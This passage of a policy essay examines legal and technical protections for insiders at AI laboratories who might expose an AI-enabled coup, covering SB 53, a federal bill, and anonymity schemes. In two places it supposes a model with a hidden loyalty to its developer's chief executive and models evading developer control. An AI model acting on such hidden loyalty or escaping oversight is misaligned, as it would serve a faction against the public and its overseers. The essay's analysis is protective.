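Companies can also try to silence employees before there is anything to expose. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits media coverage with making OpenAI back down, since the law offered him little help.

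In the insider's rule, V is the value of vindication. A company's power to cancel an insider's shares lowers V, because the insider can turn out to be right and still lose them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

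Staff at Google DeepMind in London discovered a similar restriction in autumn 2026. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising the company for life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who had also just resigned, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he had raised the clause with the company in a formal disclosure in September, and that nothing changed. Other staff then checked their contracts and found the same clause.

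Google responded within two weeks. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer restrict criticism after employment ends. Existing contracts keep the clause, and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current employees want Google to delete it from those too. Their request is reasonable, because later management could try to go back on an assurance more easily than on a signed amendment.

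### California

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report requested by the governor, laid the groundwork for the law and named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make the industry more transparent.

SB 53 has two tiers of whistleblower protection, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee may report that a company has broken SB 53's rules. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken. It is unclear who counts as a covered employee, and a lawyer or data-centre engineer who overheard something about such a danger might not.

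Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A model secretly loyal to a chief executive might do none of these before a coup began, because it would be obeying the person who runs its developer.

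An older state law fills much of that gap. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers to punish a worker for giving the authorities information that she reasonably believes shows a breach of the law, or for testifying to an official inquiry. Conspiring to overthrow the government by force is a federal crime, so an insider with evidence of a coup plot would not need to show that it met SB 53's definitions. SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact, according to the text on FindLaw.

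SB 53 protects covered employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). The law does not list journalists or outside assessors. If Korbak counted as a covered employee and sued under SB 53, his conversations with METR would probably not help him, but his warnings to managers might. If he showed that those warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

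The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes monthly updates to the person who reported, and quarterly summaries to officers and directors other than those the report implicates. A chief executive accused in a report would not receive the summary, but people he may have appointed would.

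An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court order in her favour stays in force during an appeal. Only the attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, about half the value of Kokotajlo's shares. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, in Tech Policy Press, criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. This lack is a serious weakness because a lost reputation can harm a researcher more than lost wages.

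California's voters elect the attorney general, and the governor appoints most state judges, who then face the voters. The president can't dismiss any of them, but his administration can challenge the state's laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back against China. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) records objections from governors of both parties, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, who said an executive order cannot block states. Overriding a state law takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

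Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. It would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. If Congress passed it, SB 53's first tier would shrink, because employees could no longer report breaches of the duties the bill had removed.

### The federal bill

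Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former staff of AI companies who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let foreigners steal the technology, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The last category matters most to Sayidali and colleagues because it covers dangers that no law yet forbids and has no 50-casualty threshold.

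Under the bill, an employee would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if it reached no decision within 180 days. She could win back her job and receive twice her lost pay, plus compensation. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Unlike the SEC's programme, it offers whistleblowers no reward.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that skips the usual debate and vote if no senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending in November. Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Unless a version passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters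 will have to introduce it again.

Democrats will control the new Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Grassley will lose the chair of the Judiciary Committee, but his whistleblower bill has backers in both parties. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes.

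The bill is therefore more likely to pass as part of a larger measure that the president wants to sign, and lawmakers may pair protection for staff with limits on state law. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is reworking one frontier AI bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Under that version, an insider in California would still be covered by SB 53 wherever it is stricter than the federal law.

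If the bill becomes law, the secretary of labor, whom the president can dismiss at any time, would handle complaints first. Federal judges, who serve for life, would hear cases that the Labor Department left undecided. Federal law already makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. The law expressly covers interference with that person's job. Only federal prosecutors can bring charges under it, and they answer to the president.

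### Securities regulators

Since 2002, federal law has protected employees of publicly listed companies who report shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Department of Labor handles their complaints first, and employees can go to court if the department takes too long. A 2010 law adds double back pay for people who report to the SEC, and rewards of 10 to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. SEC rules forbid agreements that stop anyone from contacting the agency, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts broke this rule.

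More laboratory staff can now use the 2002 law because more of their employers are publicly traded. Google's parent company and Meta already were, and Zvi notes in *AI #195* Anthropic's stock-market debut in autumn 2026. But the SEC could act on a coup plot only if the company had deceived investors about it, the same limit Haugen faced.

The president appoints the SEC's commissioners, with the Senate's consent. By law no more than three of the five may belong to one party, but the president does not have to fill the other seats. When Caroline Crenshaw left in January 2026, no Democrat remained. In February 2025 Trump ordered the SEC and other independent agencies to submit major rules to the White House and to follow his and the attorney general's reading of the law. The White House argued that officials who use executive power should answer to an elected president. An insider whose evidence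 implicates the president's allies would have to weigh the president's influence over the SEC before sending it there.

### Britain and the European Union

Liguori and Kirsch had a better legal position than most Americans. Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a contract term insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health and safety or one of a few other failures. Disclosing a plot to seize a state would qualify, but much of the criticism of Google's military contracts might not, and the lifetime clause could still apply to that criticism. One employee thought the clause was probably unenforceable and served mainly to intimidate.

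British law can also protect a disclosure to a journalist, if the worker has good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up, or if the failure is exceptionally serious. A worker dismissed for a protected disclosure can go to an employment tribunal, however recently they started the job. Compensation has no upper limit, and within seven days of dismissal the worker can ask the tribunal to continue the job or the pay until the full hearing. An independent commission selects the judges, and ministers cannot remove a judge over a ruling they dislike, but Parliament could change the law itself by a simple majority.

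The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report a suspected breach of the EU's AI Act anonymously. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because member states' courts enforce the directive, an engineer in San Francisco who uses the channel will struggle to get that protection.

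The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models singles out four dangers, including loss of control and large-scale manipulation, but not a takeover by the developer's own leaders. If a model had a hidden loyalty to those leaders, the developer might still be in breach of its duty to assess the model's serious risks.

National governments nominate the European commissioners, and the European Parliament approves them and can dismiss them as a group. The US government has no vote, but it can apply pressure. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American companies to censor Americans. One of them was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms.

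### Lawmakers and reporters

No general federal law protects private employees who tell a member of Congress about a danger, although section 1102.5 protects employees in California who testify to a public body's inquiry. Congressional committees, whose chairs the president cannot dismiss, can still summon the accused and demand documents. Nobody can prosecute members for what they say in the course of their work, which allowed Senator Mike Gravel to read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing in 1971.

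Whistleblowers can also testify to lower levels of government. Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council in October 2026 that the companies were being "extremely reckless". A city council has little power over a frontier laboratory, but it can put testimony on the public record.

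Going to the press offers no legal remedy, but it has produced the quickest results. Publicity won Kokotajlo his equity and got Google to act 13 days after Liguori's interview, which Kirsch's formal disclosure had not done. Going to the press also leaves the source exposed. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected crime, but it has no such exception for disclosures to journalists.

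No official can dismiss an American newspaper's editor, but prosecutors can look for the paper's sources. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak cases. She said that unauthorised disclosures undermined the president's policies and harmed the public.

### How the president treated the federal protectors

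Several of these routes lead to officials whom the president appoints. The strongest evidence of the consequences this can have comes from two bodies that protect federal employees. Laboratory staff cannot use either body, but a civil servant who learned that colleagues were plotting with a laboratory would depend on both.

The Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. By law, the president could remove its head only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025 the White House dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in an email that gave no reason. The administration's lawyers argued that the constitution gives the president all executive power, so Congress cannot make him keep an official who exercises it. A district judge ruled the dismissal unlawful and kept Dellinger in office, but on 5 March an appeals court let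 the president remove him while the case continued. Dellinger dropped the case the next day. Trump made the secretary of veterans affairs acting head of the office, and later the US trade representative, so members of his cabinet ran the office that investigates retaliation by his administration.

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal workers and can order an agency to reinstate a whistleblower. It has three seats and needs two members for a quorum. Trump dismissed one member, Cathy Harris, in February 2025, and another retired that month. A district judge reinstated Harris, but in May the Supreme Court let the government keep her out while the case continued, because it thought the government was likely to show that the board exercises considerable executive power. In December an appeals court ruled that the president could dismiss her without cause.

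From spring 2025 until October, when the Senate confirmed a new member, the Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum and could not decide appeals from its judges' rulings. This can happen without a president intending it. The board also lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022, under two presidents, and built up a backlog of about 3,800 cases.

Trump also acted against individuals. On 9 April 2025 he signed memoranda withdrawing any security clearances held by Miles Taylor and Christopher Krebs and ordering reviews of their conduct in office. Taylor had criticised him anonymously in the *New York Times* in 2018 while a homeland security official, and Krebs had called the 2020 election secure while head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The White House accused Taylor of disclosing sensitive information to sell a book, and Krebs of abusing his position to suppress conservative views and of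 falsely denying that the election was rigged. Judges had rejected dozens of lawsuits over that election for lack of evidence or on legal grounds.

The memoranda also suspended clearances at organisations connected with the two men, including SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. He resigned within days to fight the order. Frontier laboratories would be vulnerable to the same pressure. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI were among eight companies that agreed to put their AI on classified military networks. A company with such an agreement would have a reason to part with an engineer the president had singled out.

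No court ruled on the Taylor and Krebs memoranda in 2025, but judges did stop similar measures. Four struck down orders punishing law firms whose clients or lawyers Trump objected to, and in December another blocked the withdrawal of a security clearance from Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Federal judges did not, in the end, save the officials whose job was to protect whistleblowers.

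### Three futures

The value of each route depends on how much the accused control. An engineer in the United States might accuse leaders who control only their company, are allied with the national executive, or have taken over the state.

| Route | They control one company | They are allied with the executive | They control the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general and courts | Open | Open, though Washington may attack the law | Open only while the state holds out |
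| Department of Labor and federal prosecutors | Open for fraud and other crimes | Unreliable | Closed |
| SEC | Open | Unreliable | Closed |
| Federal courts | Open | Open but slow | Closed or obedient |
| Congress | Open | Open if opponents run a chamber | Closed or obedient |
| American press | Open | Open, but sources are easier to trace | Closed or censored |
| British tribunals | Open only to staff in Britain | Open only to staff in Britain | Open only to staff in Britain |
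| EU AI Office | Open for reports | Open for reports | Open for reports |

If the accused control only one company, the engineer is in a position like Erika Cheung's at Theranos. Her main problems are money and the limits of the law. She may lose her job and her shares, as many whistleblowers in other industries did, and she has to get her evidence to someone on the statute's list.

If the accused are allied with the executive, the choice of recipient matters much more. California law formally protects an employee who reports to "a federal authority", but the report could reveal her name to the people she is accusing. The state attorney general, a congressional committee run by the president's opponents, and a lawyer who can reach a federal judge are safer recipients. From January 2027, the president's opponents will run both chambers of Congress.

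The military contracts do not show that such an alliance exists, since governments routinely buy from technology companies and Anthropic was not on the Pentagon's list. A president may still take an executive's side in a scandal.

Timing is also a problem in the second future, because an AI-enabled coup might be over in less time than the courts took to decide Dellinger's fate. They took less than a month, which is unusually fast, and he still lost.

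If the accused controlled the state, the federal routes would all close at once, because one person would appoint everyone who runs them. States have their own police, courts and elected officials, so California might resist for a time, but only if the new rulers could not command the army and the software that runs it. The foreign routes would survive in a limited form. An engineer in London could still take her case to a tribunal, but her American employer could ignore its award, and the British government might fear offending Washington. The AI Office could still receive evidence and fine a company's European business, but it could not free an imprisoned whistleblower.

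Back pay, reinstatement, damages and rewards require a court or agency that is still willing to order them. In the insider's rule, they raise V but do not reduce L. In the worked example where L is 1,000, a law that doubled V from 10 to 20 would add 6 to the weight for speaking, while the weight for silence is 365.

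## Protection that does not depend on the future government

Economists and computer scientists have designed protections that work before any retaliation, by disguising who spoke or keeping names secret until enough people have signed. Their proofs depend on assumptions about what the accused can and cannot see. An insider who exposes a coup needs to know whether those assumptions would still hold if the accused won and sent the police to search the offices of whoever received her report.

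*Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the kind of opponent that such a design has to withstand. It models whistleblowing as a game with stock characters, as cryptographers do. Alice wants to expose her boss, Max, and takes her evidence to Duncan, a reporter. Max's ally Tom can use lawyers, money or violence. Harry, a regulator, would like to protect Alice. The public may back either side or neither.

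If the public backs Tom, the story disappears, and Alice goes to jail if Tom thinks identifying her is worth the expense. If the public backs Duncan, the story comes out, but Alice can still go to jail if Harry is weak. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues expect Harry to be stronger than Tom under the rule of law, at least in the long run, and Tom to be stronger in a corrupt state. They do not discuss coups, but a successful coup is the worst case of their game, since Tom then commands the police and Harry answers to him. They also warn that Tom may confiscate devices, and that just having an app for leaking on her phone could incriminate Alice.

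### Investigating without a complaint

An authority that investigates only after a complaint exposes the complainant, because the accused can infer from any investigation that somebody spoke. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014 working paper, final version 2019), Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyse a remedy in which the authority sometimes investigates without a report, so that an investigation no longer proves that anyone spoke. They call this garbling because it deliberately blurs a signal.

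Suppose one engineer can report her employer, and the employer believes that 10% of people in her position would. The authority investigates 60% of the time if it receives a report and 30% of the time if it does not. In 100 cases, ten engineers report and the authority investigates six of their employers. The other 90 keep quiet, and it investigates 27 of their employers anyway. Only six of the 33 investigations follow a report, so an investigation raises the employer's suspicion of the engineer from 10% to about 18%.

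| Chance of investigation after a report | Chance without a report | Suspicion after an investigation | Suspicion if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 100% | 4.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 53% | 4.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% | 6.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 10% | 10% |

The last line gives perfect protection, but only because the authority ignores the reports.

Garbling lowers d, the chance in the insider's rule that the accused find out who spoke, but perhaps not to the level of about 3.4% that the insider in the worked example needs when L is 1,000. If the winners punish her with a probability equal to their suspicion, a ratio of 0.6 to 0.3 lowers d that far only when their initial suspicion is 1.7% or less, for instance because about 60 people were equally likely to have spoken.

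Garbling also makes threats harder to sustain. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, the accused commits in advance to punishing the insider if there is an investigation. If the authority investigates only after a report, the frightened insider stays silent and the accused never has to carry out the threat. If the authority sometimes investigates without a report, he has to punish insiders who said nothing, and each punishment is a burden to him. Once that burden is large enough, he stops trying to silence the insider.

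Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate this with invented payoffs, in which each unit of harm to the insider reduces the accused's payoff by 20. Under their formulas, the best policy is to investigate half of the cases with a report and about 5% of those without one. The authority deliberately ignores half of the reports so that it can investigate fewer innocent people while keeping the same ratio between the two probabilities of investigation.

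That result depends on it being costly to punish a whistleblower. An employer who harasses a whistleblower risks a lawsuit, but a ruler who controls the courts does not. If the cost per unit of harm is 1 instead of 20, then under the same formulas the authority has to investigate about 28% of the cases without a report. As the cost approaches zero, it has to investigate as often without a report as with one, which makes reports useless. Chassang and Padró i Miquel do not consider such a ruler, but extending their model to one suggests that garbling works worst against the people an insider most needs protection from.

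The authority's files are a separate danger, because plotters who seized them would learn of every report, including those the authority had ignored. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model does not cover a seizure. It allows for leaks from an investigation that has begun, but assumes that the accused learns nothing when there is no investigation.

They also propose a variant that would leave much less to seize. The insider privately picks one of two lotteries. One gives a 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.3, and picking the 0.6 lottery counts as a report. The authority records only the result and investigates whenever it is a 1. It can still estimate what share of insiders are reporting. If 33% of the results are 1s, the estimate is (0.33 − 0.3) ÷ (0.6 − 0.3), or 10%. But the authority never learns which lottery any one insider picked, so nobody could find that out from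 its files.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest the lotteries to let an authority keep to a random policy without openly discarding reports. By inference, the lotteries would also survive a seizure, but only if the device that runs them keeps no record of the choice. They also transmit only a yes or a no, so an insider cannot use them to hand over documents. Schäfer's disclosure was effective because he had Best's drafts.

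There is little real-world evidence on garbling. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked the accounts of listed companies. Until 2004 it investigated only after complaints and received about four a year. It then began to examine some companies every year whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints averaged 50 a year from 2005 to 2011. One explanation is that a company's own auditors could now complain without the investigation identifying them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this an anecdote and accept that other explanations are possible.

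### Hiding one report among many

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, July 2026) offers a more exact guarantee. It considers an auditor who receives reports about several organisations and repeatedly chooses one to audit. One intended case is developers of advanced AI, whose employees may notice dangers before outsiders do.

Richter and Kusner compare two worlds that are identical except that only one contains a particular report. The accused has to work out which world he is in. He sees the whole sequence of audits, knows exactly how the auditor chooses them and may know about every other report. Richter and Kusner require that the probability of any set of possible audit sequences differ between the two worlds by no more than a small number, δ. For any test the accused applies to the sequence, the probability of detecting the report is then at most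 δ higher than the probability of a false alarm.

If the accused starts out thinking the report is as likely to exist as not, the audits can improve his chance of guessing correctly by at most δ/2. With a δ of 0.1, his chance rises from 50% to at most 55%. The limit applies to each report, so an insider who files three could raise the accused's chance to 65%. The garbling example gives weaker protection, because one report changes the chance of an investigation by 0.3.

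The guarantee leaves the auditor with fewer useful audits. One method is to audit the organisation with the most reports some of the time, and otherwise to ignore the reports and pick an organisation at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this method must pick at random nearly all the time to protect anyone. With ten organisations and a δ of 0.1, the auditor has to choose at random in at least 89% of cases. It then audits the most-reported organisation at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% if it always chose at random.

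Their own method counts the reports about each organisation, adds random noise to the counts and audits the organisation with the highest result. That organisation's count then resets to zero. A big enough lead can outweigh the noise. For a single choice between two organisations with a δ of 0.1, their formula implies that one report raises the chance of auditing the right organisation from 50% to about 57%, while ten reports raise it to 96%. The noise must increase with the number of audits, but only slowly. In simulations the method did much better than mostly random auditing, though Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits to test it on.

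A coup plot known to a handful of engineers will rarely produce ten reports. The guarantee also limits what a single report can achieve, though Richter and Kusner do not draw this conclusion. If one report can change the probability of any set of audits by at most δ, the same bound applies to anything that depends only on those audits. So q1 − q0 is at most δ for an insider whose report could stop the plot only by influencing which organisation the auditor picks. Making δ smaller lowers d, but it also makes her report less likely to decide whether the plot is stopped. This limit does not apply if the auditor calls the police as soon as the report arrives, but the guarantee does not hide a police raid.

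The guarantee also does not cover seizure of the reports. Richter and Kusner trust the auditor to keep the reports secret, and they exclude leaks from access logs and retaliation based on other information. They do not discuss an auditor controlled by the accused. Their auditor holds the exact reports and adds noise only when choosing whom to audit, so seized files would show whatever the reports reveal about who wrote them. They suggest that scrambling each report before the auditor receives it would probably protect insiders from an untrustworthy auditor. That would also help against a seizure, but it would make audits inaccurate again.

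### Names held until enough people sign

Garbling and noisy counts are meant to make an insider hard to identify. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, proposes a way for insiders to come forward together. People secretly sign a statement, and a custodian publishes all the names at once when a fixed number have signed. If too few sign, the custodian destroys the list without publishing any names. Cashman's example is a letter that becomes public only when 200 members of a university's faculty have signed. He suggests that employees could use the same method to report wrongdoing jointly to a regulator or a group of trustees.

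Conditional disclosure would help the ten engineers described earlier, each of whom kept quiet because she expected the others to. With a threshold of nine signatures, nobody would have to speak alone. The ninth signature raises the plot's chance of failing from 0.5 to 0.99. Even with an L of 1,000, the engineer who adds it is better off by about 47, on the scale of the worked example, than if she stayed silent. Conditional disclosure therefore works mainly by raising q1.

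Cashman compares the contract with inviting people to speak openly. His proof requires a vanguard, meaning some people who will sign whatever the others do. The threshold must be low enough to reach, but high enough that people can bear to be named in a group of that size. Signing also takes some effort, even when the attempt fails. In one illustration, the harm to a person of being named alone is set at 1, the vanguard is a fifth of the group and the threshold is 70%. People then join if speaking out is worth at least 0.31 to them, compared with 0.40 without the contract. This modest gain could matter in a group where many people are close to speaking.

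The signers also have to trust the custodian, whom the accused may have set up to collect names. Under Cashman's formula, with the figures from his illustration, the contract does better than speaking openly only if signers are more than 96% sure that the custodian is honest. The more harm a leak would do, the surer they have to be, and leaking the names of people who opposed a coup would do far more harm than leaking the names on a faculty letter.

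Cashman's formula covers a custodian who was dishonest from the start. His paper does not apply it to an honest custodian whose files the police seize, but a seizure would hurt the signers in the same way. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that exactly eight of the others will sign and that too few will. With an L of 1,000, she should sign only if the chance that the plotters would find the unfinished list after winning is below about 9%.

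In an appendix, Cashman proposes protecting against coercion of the custodian by encrypting the list and dividing the key among several trustees, a fixed number of whom must cooperate to open it. If too few people sign, the trustees erase their parts. If three of five trustees must cooperate, a hostile government would have to capture three to read the list, which would also stop the other two from publishing a list with enough signatures. If four must cooperate, the government would need to capture four to read the list but only two to block publication.

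Cashman recommends trustees from institutions with different interests. To withstand a state, they would also have to live in different countries, a step he does not discuss. Working prototypes of similar systems exist, but his full design still has to be built and audited.

A more serious difficulty is that Cashman assumes each person's punishment shrinks as the group grows. This is reasonable for an employer, who has limited time and money for fighting employees. Cashman accepts that if the accused can punish each additional person just as easily, the contract gives no protection and is worse than speaking openly, since signing it takes extra trouble. He adds that a large group may provoke harsher treatment. Rulers who control the police could arrest all ten engineers, so the contract would have to help defeat the plot before they took over.

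Plotters could also infiltrate the list, push it over its threshold, and then disown the statement, leaving the other signers exposed in a smaller group. If 100 people have to stand by the statement for it to be safe, and up to 20 might recant, the custodian should wait for 120 signatures. An infiltrator would also learn that the campaign exists, which could be enough for the plotters to start searching for the organisers. Cashman treats concealing a failed campaign as a separate problem from concealing its signers, and says that concealing the campaign requires private recruitment. Private recruitment is slow, and the plotters may act before enough people have signed.

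### Copies in several countries

Salye's copies survived in a village house after the Kremlin's own file had gone missing. An insider can protect her evidence better by leaving copies with lawyers, journalists or a court in several countries before she speaks. This raises q1, because the plotters cannot stop the exposure by seizing one set of papers. It also makes vindication more likely if the regime later falls, which adds to V. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues recommend keeping the time between handing over evidence and publishing it as close to zero as possible, so that Tom has no chance to intervene. Copies that stay sealed until the coup has succeeded are released too late to change q1.

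The main weakness is that every additional holder may expose the insider. If each of five holders has a 2% chance of leaking her name or suffering a break-in, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%, about three times what the insider in the worked example could accept. Splitting a key so that three of the five must cooperate to use it reduces that to less than 0.01%, but only if one holder's failure doesn't make the others' more likely. That would not be true of five lawyers in the same capital after a coup there. The copies also don't reduce L if the rulers already know who made them.

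Copies abroad also preserve forgeries, and the accused may have no chance to examine them. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues warn that governments may send bogus sources to discredit a newspaper, and ask how a reporter can check a source without creating a record that somebody could later seize. They suggest that a soldier could send a photograph of her military identity card in a message that deletes itself after five minutes. This would show that she is in the army, but her documents would still need checking.

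### A country to go to

Asylum lowers L, because the new rulers cannot easily arrest someone who has left. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues use the example of Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013. In their game, the Russian government played Harry and was strong enough to keep Snowden out of an American prison. For the insider in the worked example, exile would have to lower L to 37.5, its break-even value.

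Asylum is difficult to arrange beforehand. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country with a well-founded fear of persecution, and an insider who has told nobody has little to fear yet. Litvinenko got asylum only after he had fled. A written promise from another government is more practical, as is a work or residence permit for the insider and her family if she can get one without attracting attention.

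Beri and Baker recommend that officials consider S visas for foreign AI whistleblowers. The United States issues these visas to informants who help its criminal investigations. An S visa could help a foreign engineer at an American laboratory, whose right to stay may depend on her job. But it would not protect her if the people she accused took over the US government, because they could then cancel it.

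The main weakness of refuge abroad is that the whistleblower depends on the host government, which may trade her for something it wants or fail to protect her, as Britain failed to protect Litvinenko. Her evidence also becomes easier to dismiss if she gives it from a rival power's territory, since the accused can call her a spy. An offer of residence would also give some people a reason to invent a plot, so the host government would want to check their stories first, which takes time an insider may not have.

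### Rewards from another jurisdiction

A reward raises V. Beri and Baker found that money was part of the motive in 27% of their cases, although rewards were seldom available. They recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their reports. Many tax authorities also reward employees who report their companies, according to Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues. But a share of the penalties, like the SEC's awards, is worth nothing if the accused take control of the state.

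A foreign government could instead pay as soon as it has verified the evidence, whatever happens afterwards. In the worked example with an L of 1,000, a reward paid only if the plot fails must be worth about 578 to the insider, while one paid in any case must be worth only 347. That is still more than thirty times the value of vindication in the example. She could not spend the reward if she were in prison, so rewards would work better combined with a safe place to live.

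The danger of false accusation is greatest with rewards, because they give people who know of no plot a reason to invent one. Rewards also make true evidence easier to attack, as at Duterte's trial, and payment by a foreign rival would look even worse. An American engineer would also have to consider that US law makes it a crime to pass on trade secrets knowing that this will benefit a foreign government.

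### Immunity for the first accomplice

People who know about a plot have often helped with it. Between 20 and 33% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were complicit in the wrongdoing they reported, and the share is probably higher among people whom plotters trust with their plans. These accomplices may face prison if the plot fails, even if they helped to stop it. Kwak was sentenced to nine years, although he had confessed within a week.

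Immunity raises V for an accomplice. If prosecution reduced V from 10 to −60 in the worked example, her reasons to speak would total −23.5, and she would keep quiet even if L were only 30. Immunity would restore the total to 18.5, enough to outweigh the 15.8 for keeping quiet. It would not change her decision if L were 1,000. Like Ercole's amnesty for colleagues, immunity matters only if the existing government survives.

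Restricting immunity to the first person who reports would also make silence riskier, since each accomplice would know that another might report first, and it would give the plotters more reason to distrust one another. But this conflicts with conditional disclosure, because the ten engineers could not wait for a ninth signature while each tried to be the first to report. Cashman points out that when only the first reporter gets a reward, other people's willingness to take part can make a person less willing to do so.

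The main weakness is that the insider has to find an official who can grant immunity and is not part of the plot, which was Kwak's difficulty before martial law. A race also encourages people to report before they have good evidence and to exaggerate what others did. The chief plotter might report first and blame his subordinates. Prosecutors could reduce these risks by excluding leaders, demanding evidence they can check and withdrawing immunity from anyone who lies.

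### The accuser who lies

Deniability protects liars as well as honest insiders. Chassang and Padró i Miquel allow for malicious insiders, who gain when the authority investigates an innocent person. In one of their examples, when the authority investigates more often and gives insiders better deniability, expected complaints fall from 70% of cases to 30%, while corruption rises from zero to 30%. An official who judged the policy by the number of complaints would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

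Chassang and Padró i Miquel also prove that an authority cannot infer how much corruption there is from the number of complaints under a single policy. To learn anything about it, the authority has to try several policies, raising both probabilities of investigation while keeping their ratio constant, and watch how the complaints change. An agency that deals with thousands of clinics or companies can do this, but a government that receives one warning of a coup has nothing to compare it with.

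False warnings also do more damage in politics than in business, because a government can use an alleged plot as an excuse to take emergency powers. Best's drafts rested on an imagined communist rising. If an anonymous report were enough for arrests, anyone who wanted such an excuse could write the report themselves. An authority can reduce this danger by treating a report only as a reason to look for evidence that others can check, as Leuschner did when he ordered searches on the day Schäfer came forward.

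Penalties for proven lies would also help make true an assumption of Chassang and Padró i Miquel, that once an investigation is under way, an insider is at least as well off having told the truth. But an authority that has recorded only the result of a lottery cannot impose such penalties, because its files do not identify liars, just as they would not identify truthful insiders to a new government.
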